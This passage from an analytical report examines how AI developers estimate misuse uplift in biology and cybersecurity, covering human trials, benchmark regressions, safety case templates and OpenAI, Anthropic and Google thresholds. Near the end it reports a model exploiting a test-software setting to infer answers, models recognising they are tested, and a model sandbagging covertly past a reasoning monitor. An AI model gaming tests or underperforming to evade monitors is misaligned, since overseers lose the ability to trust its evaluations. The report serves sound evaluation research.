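Choosing a step of moderate difficulty also reduces the number of people needed. If 6.6% of people succeeded without a model, as in Active Site's core sequence, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. If 30% succeeded, they would need about 42 in each group.

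The result can depend on which step is tested, though. A trial of cell culture alone would have pointed towards a benefit from mid-2025 models, while a trial of cloning alone would have pointed slightly the other way. To rule out a large gain in the whole task, researchers would have to test every step where the model might help and check how the effects combine.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

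Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past human trials to estimate the uplift from new models. The estimate would come from a regression, an equation fitted to earlier results:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the earlier trials. The formula usually also includes a constant. The benchmarks might cover graduate-level knowledge and instruction following for biology, and general coding and exploit writing for cybersecurity. Developers would run human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift passed a set threshold.

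The equation needs trials of many models on the same task, with similar users and the same baseline. The public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated in January 2026 fall far short of that. Four of the nine entries give no uplift ratio, and the other five give a total of nine ratios for several tasks. The two best-matched sets, both from Anthropic, cover three models each.

Three models are too few to fit even a simple equation predicting uplift from benchmark scores. With one benchmark and a constant, the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark's weight extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about two in a large sample. With two benchmarks and a constant, the equation would normally fit all three results exactly, even if both benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

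The existing ratios also vary in ways that benchmark scores can't explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but a later trial of the same kind of task gave 1.5 for that model. The model's ratio for reconstructing a virus was 1.32. Larger trials can't easily supply the missing data, because participants in the Active Site study and in Zhang and colleagues' study could use several models, so no single set of benchmark scores can be matched to the results.

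Even with more data, a new model may score higher than any model in the earlier trials, and the equation may not hold in that range. Using the prediction to decide which models to test could also leave a dangerous model untested. If developers spot-checked one in ten of the models predicted to be safe, a model whose uplift the equation had badly underestimated would have a 90% chance of not getting a human trial.

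### Testing whether a proxy predicts the target

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a way to check proxy tasks. Experts would rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it. From these ratings, researchers would calculate S, a measure of how similar a proxy is to the target task. They would measure uplift on both tasks for many proxy–target pairs and call a proxy valid if the correlation reached at least 0.25. A fitted curve would then estimate the chance that a proxy with a given similarity is valid:

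P(valid | S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

In their worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. They use a similarity of 0.78 and assume β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say these values are only illustrative. With the same β₀ and β₁, a proxy with zero similarity would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the example is no evidence that this proxy works.

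The proposed standard is also low. A correlation of 0.25 means that uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target. Elsewhere in the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.5. Correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. If uplift on the target were always three times uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer who assumed the two were equal would badly underestimate the danger.

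Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% probability would take about 123 pairs of tasks, and each pair needs two measurements of uplift. Nobody can ethically take the second measurement for a real attack. Researchers can test whether gains on one safe task predict gains on a similar safe task, but they must then assume that the same relation holds for the harmful task. The contrast between virology questions and laboratory work shows how risky that assumption can be.

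### Which tests can raise an alarm and which can reassure

A substitute test can warn of possible uplift without measuring it accurately, because a developer can respond to a false alarm by adding safeguards or running a human trial. A high score on troubleshooting questions is enough for a warning. So is an agent completing a step where many people fail, or succeeding after a hint that its likely users could give. Reports from experts who have worked with the model can also justify a closer look. Simulated novices are less useful because their mistakes and knowledge can differ so much from those of real people.

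A developer needs more evidence to reassure people, because it has to show that a large gain is unlikely. Short trials can do this for the steps and users they cover if the confidence intervals exclude any gain large enough to matter. Forecasts, expert impressions and simulated novices can't do it alone, and the regression is based on too little data.

Question sets and agent tests can support the narrower claim that a model is still well short of a danger level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a safety buffer below that level, measured in computing power or months of progress, and choosing test results that would show a model had not yet reached the buffer. It presents human trials as most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help different attackers.

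The claim is easier to defend when a human trial has already tested a stronger model. If a new model did worse than the models in Active Site's trial across a wide range of relevant questions and practical tasks, a developer could reasonably argue that the trial's upper limit also applied to similar novices using the new model. If the new model did better, cheap tests could not show that the limit still held. Several reassuring scores would add less evidence than they seem to if the model worked alone in every test, because the tests could all miss the same way of helping a person.

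## How safety cases and release decisions treat the gap

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much it would help every kind of user. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision, so critics can see where it relies on a test of the model alone. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a cyber safety case template that states the claims connecting a test score to the conclusion that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

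### From the top claim to a test score

Under the template, a developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or other evidence can support them directly. The main chain has six claims:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. Neither conventional attacks, which use known techniques, nor novel ones make the risk unacceptable.
3. For conventional attacks, the model does not enable any of the risk models that the developer has identified. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target.
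4. The model performs below a set threshold on proxy tasks that represent each risk model.
5. It does so in every evaluation setup that the risk model calls for.
6. The results contain no serious errors, and the evaluators elicited the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires.

Testing can only partly support the second claim, because nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. The developer therefore has to watch for novel attacks after release and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

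In the example risk model, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.

A developer who uses a model's poor scores on a set of challenges to argue that it cannot help a particular attacker must also argue that the challenges and test conditions represent a real attack. For steps like this one, Goemans and colleagues give reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported, which they call defeaters. One defeater is that evaluators may pick tasks on which the model does badly, perhaps because of commercial pressure to release it.

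In the third claim, the model "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert if it cannot raise their performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next class up. A technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst or engineer, who has some technical background but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack.

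Under this definition, a model can help non-experts a good deal without giving them uplift. Suppose non-experts without the model solve 4 of 40 challenges and apprentices solve 16. If non-experts with the model solve 14, they solve three and a half times as many as those without it, but by the template's definition they have received no uplift.

The template also lets a developer focus on the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern under other risk models. This is plausible if more demanding attacks require everything that basic ones do and more, but less plausible for a skilled user who is stuck on one step.

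### Where the model's score replaces the person's

The fifth claim is about the choice of test setup. Goemans and colleagues describe fully automated tests, automated tests with human oversight, and human uplift experiments. They see a use for both experiments, which show how far a model lowers the skill an attacker needs, and automated tests, which cover attackers who build an agent around the model.

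However, they work out the details for only one setup, an automated test with human oversight. In this test, a person can give the model extra prompts, adjust its software or offer other guidance. Evaluators can vary the amount of guidance to find the least the model needs to succeed.

Testing a model with an evaluator's help is closer to real use than testing it alone, but it measures how much the person improves the model's performance, not how much the model improves the person's. The evaluator may also know far more than a data analyst would.

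The thresholds in the fourth claim depend on human baselines, meaning how well non-experts and apprentices would do on the same challenges with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal way to measure these, but also allow expert estimates. Their example of a claim narrow enough to test is that the AI system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline. That claim compares the model alone with an apprentice, but the risk model is about a non-expert who has the model's help.

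The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that out of 20 challenges, a non-expert solves 5, the model solves 8 and an apprentice solves 10. The model is below the threshold. If the model's 8 include all of the non-expert's 5, the two together might solve only 8. If the model solves none of those 5, they could solve 13 and pass the threshold. The developer would have to compare results challenge by challenge to tell which case applies, and even then would miss any challenges that the two could solve together but neither could solve alone.

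Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater, which is that adding up scores within or between sets of tasks may hide interactions. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and a person has a 5% chance of finding one and a 60% chance of exploiting it. The table compares two invented models with the same average score.

| | Finding | Exploiting | Average | Whole attack, model alone | Whole attack, with this person |
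|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 48% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 24% |

The last column assumes that either the person or the model does each step, whichever is better at it. Model A never completes an attack alone, yet it helps this person twice as much as Model B does. A developer who kept the two scores separate would at least see that Model A was good at finding flaws.

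Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reliable data on human uplift "reduces the credibility of an inability safety case". They also doubt that experiments can fully supply such data, because participants lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. Their template therefore shows developers where to put evidence about people, but it does not show that an automated test score can replace that evidence.

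### What the largest developers decide, and for which users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds for misuse, but the thresholds refer to different users and different kinds of help.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Latest stated finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High (September 2026) |
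| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or do the full engineering work without people | OpenAI places Astra below it |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Attack hardened targets without human guidance | OpenAI says Astra reaches it |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having this ability (June and July 2026) |
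| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 below it (September 2026) |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google said in July 2026 that no model had reached a critical level |

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their best models can't help with known biological threats. They treat those models as dangerous in this area and rely on safeguards. They still argue that their models can't help experts with novel weapons, but a model's failure when working alone is the weakest evidence when the users are experts.

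### OpenAI's tests for novices and for experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on four sets of questions about these skills and compared its scores with thresholds based on expert performance. Astra refuses some biology questions, so OpenAI also calculated its scores with every refusal counted as correct.

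| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed only two of the four thresholds before the adjustment and three after it. The adjusted scores are deliberately high estimates, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

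OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change this conclusion. High scores on questions like these did not lead to large laboratory gains for novices in Active Site's trial, but they are a reasonable basis for a precaution.

In 2025, OpenAI likewise activated its safeguards for High capability for ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 that year, after testing it in several ways. Its *System card* (2025) reports expert red-teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and trials in which people planned how to acquire weapons.

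OpenAI used low test scores to support its conclusion that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. It gave Astra four tests of abilities related to biological design, three of them new, and Astra fell short on all four. In one of the new tests, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

OpenAI argues that a low score on the protein test is informative because the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it may also lack the harder ability. This is a reasonable argument about what Astra can do alone. OpenAI also reduced the effect of refusals by testing a version of the model that it had trained to help with such requests.

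The Critical level covers both a model working without people and uplift to an expert, but none of the four tests had an expert work with Astra. An expert might choose a better question, reject bad suggestions or use the model for a part of the project that does not involve these predictions. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had seen generate designable proteins within the limits of its design task. A model can therefore miss the thresholds on OpenAI's prediction tests and still make progress on related work.

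The thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI says that setting thresholds for the three new tests is difficult, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also scored 0% on an older test of protein binding, on which the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because some versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

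In cybersecurity, a test of the model alone fits OpenAI's Critical threshold much better. As OpenAI states it, a model meets the threshold if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. Both criteria concern what the model can do autonomously, so evaluators don't have to infer anything about a human partner.

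OpenAI also acted before it was certain about Astra. In August 2026, before finishing its assessment, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. According to the system card, it then strengthened its controls on Astra and paused work that did not comply with them. By the time of release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would have been running a Critical model under weaker controls in the meantime.

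### Anthropic's evidence about experts

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in June 2026 and did the same for Claude Opus 5. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the earlier Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold because it could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts time. Anthropic did not require a model to make a weapon alone before acting on CB-1.

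Anthropic still judges how much help weaker models give. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

CB-2 is harder to assess because the people concerned are already specialists. In its September 2026 review of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR described Anthropic's tests as focusing on whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. The most recent automated test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also relied on human-run tests, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

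Accelerating a team's work is different from substituting for its specialists. A model that let a team finish a project in one year instead of two would help it a great deal, but could still fall short of CB-2 if the team needed every one of its specialists.

Anthropic has also reduced the weight it puts on single thresholds. *RSP Evaluations* explains that, under the policy version adopted in February 2026, the company places less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This makes it easier to consider several kinds of evidence, but harder for outsiders to tell which result would have changed the decision.

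### When Google requires a safety case

Google's April 2026 framework measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google considers the risk acceptable, because such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must prepare a safety case before releasing it to the public.

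Google therefore requires a safety case only after the inability argument has failed. A wrong inference from a model's failure on a test would matter earlier, when Google decides that the model is below the capability level. Google has other checks at that stage, including alert thresholds, outside testing and expert review. But unlike the template, its framework does not require anyone to set out the claims connecting a low score to low uplift.

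Google also changes the baseline partway through the process. It decides whether a model has reached a capability level by comparing it with a world that has no generative AI. When it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. The same model could therefore give attackers large uplift compared with having no generative AI, but almost none compared with using other public models.

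In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from CBRN misuse highly uncertain because there is little historical and empirical data. It used the estimates mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

In July 2026, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quoted Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, as saying that Google would not launch a model that had reached a critical level unless it had appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached one. Google's position seems to have become less certain with Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report it published in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the summary of the safety assessment to mean that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Those thresholds also cover manipulation, AI research and loss of control, so this does not by itself mean that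 Google found the model might give attackers dangerous help.

Mowshowitz also reports that Argon recognises much more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses test awareness and deliberate underperformance in part of its CBRN assessment. Both matter for an inability argument, because a model that behaves differently in tests can fail them for reasons that do not apply when it is helping a user.

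### Claims that a misuse inability case needs

METR (2025) wrote an example of a framework that a developer might adopt, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, the developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether they are acceptable. METR warns that the example may not fully follow the Code, so readers cannot use it to determine whether the Code calls for developers to run human uplift studies.

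The table below lists what a developer would need to show, beyond a model's failure when working alone, to conclude that the model gives people little uplift. It is a synthesis of the trials, agent tests and arguments discussed so far, not a standard adopted by Goemans and colleagues, a developer or a regulator.

| | Claim | Evidence for it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | The model gives no important help at any step where the user is likely to fail | Tests of each step, including late steps that start from a prepared position, and data on where people fail unaided | The model stopped early, so nobody tested it on the later steps |
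| User | This holds for every kind of user in the risk model | Trials with novices and skilled users, with intervals that exclude the smallest gain of concern | A skilled user supplies what the model lacked |
| Checking | Users cannot cheaply pick out the model's occasional good answers | The success rate over as many attempts as a user could check, and the time each check takes | Users can run the output and see at once whether it works |
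| Planning | The model's advice on routes, order and materials does not make success more likely | Plans that people write with and without the model and that others carry out on a safe task | The model plans well but executes badly |
| Speed | The model does not save enough time or money to allow many more attempts or targets | Time and cost for people with and without the model, including failed attempts | Each attempt is no likelier to succeed, but attackers make more of them |
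| Elicitation | Attackers could not get much more from the model than the evaluators did | Tuned software, fine-tuning, repeated attempts, tests without refusals and checks for deliberate underperformance | Someone builds a better agent after release, or the model hides an ability |

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the user. If the user is a novice who only passes a model's commands to a computer, an agent's failure after thorough elicitation is substantial evidence for the claims about steps and checking. If the user is a trained biologist or a professional hacker, each claim needs separate evidence. A developer can also leave out a claim that does not apply. For example, planning help matters little if the risk model concerns an attacker who already has a sound plan.

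The table shows where the evidence is thin for OpenAI's decision that Astra is below Critical in biology. The four design tests relate to some of the steps an expert would take, and the specially trained version of Astra strengthens the claim about elicitation. The tests do not measure how quickly an expert could sift Astra's suggestions, or how much sooner a project would finish with its help.

Elicitation has become harder to demonstrate since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was very unlikely in the models of the time. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we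 would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A clean report from such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that Astra did not hold back in the real evaluations. The result does not show that it did, because Astra was following instructions in this test.

The whole set of claims is also less certain than any single claim. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and suggest that future safety cases assign probabilities instead. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the six claims in the table, and the claims were independent, it could be only 53% confident that all six were true. To be 90% confident in all six, it would need to be about 98% confident in each. Few trials or tests so far could support that much confidence for skilled users. A developer without such evidence can limit its conclusion to novices, or add safeguards while the question is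 open, as OpenAI did with Astra.
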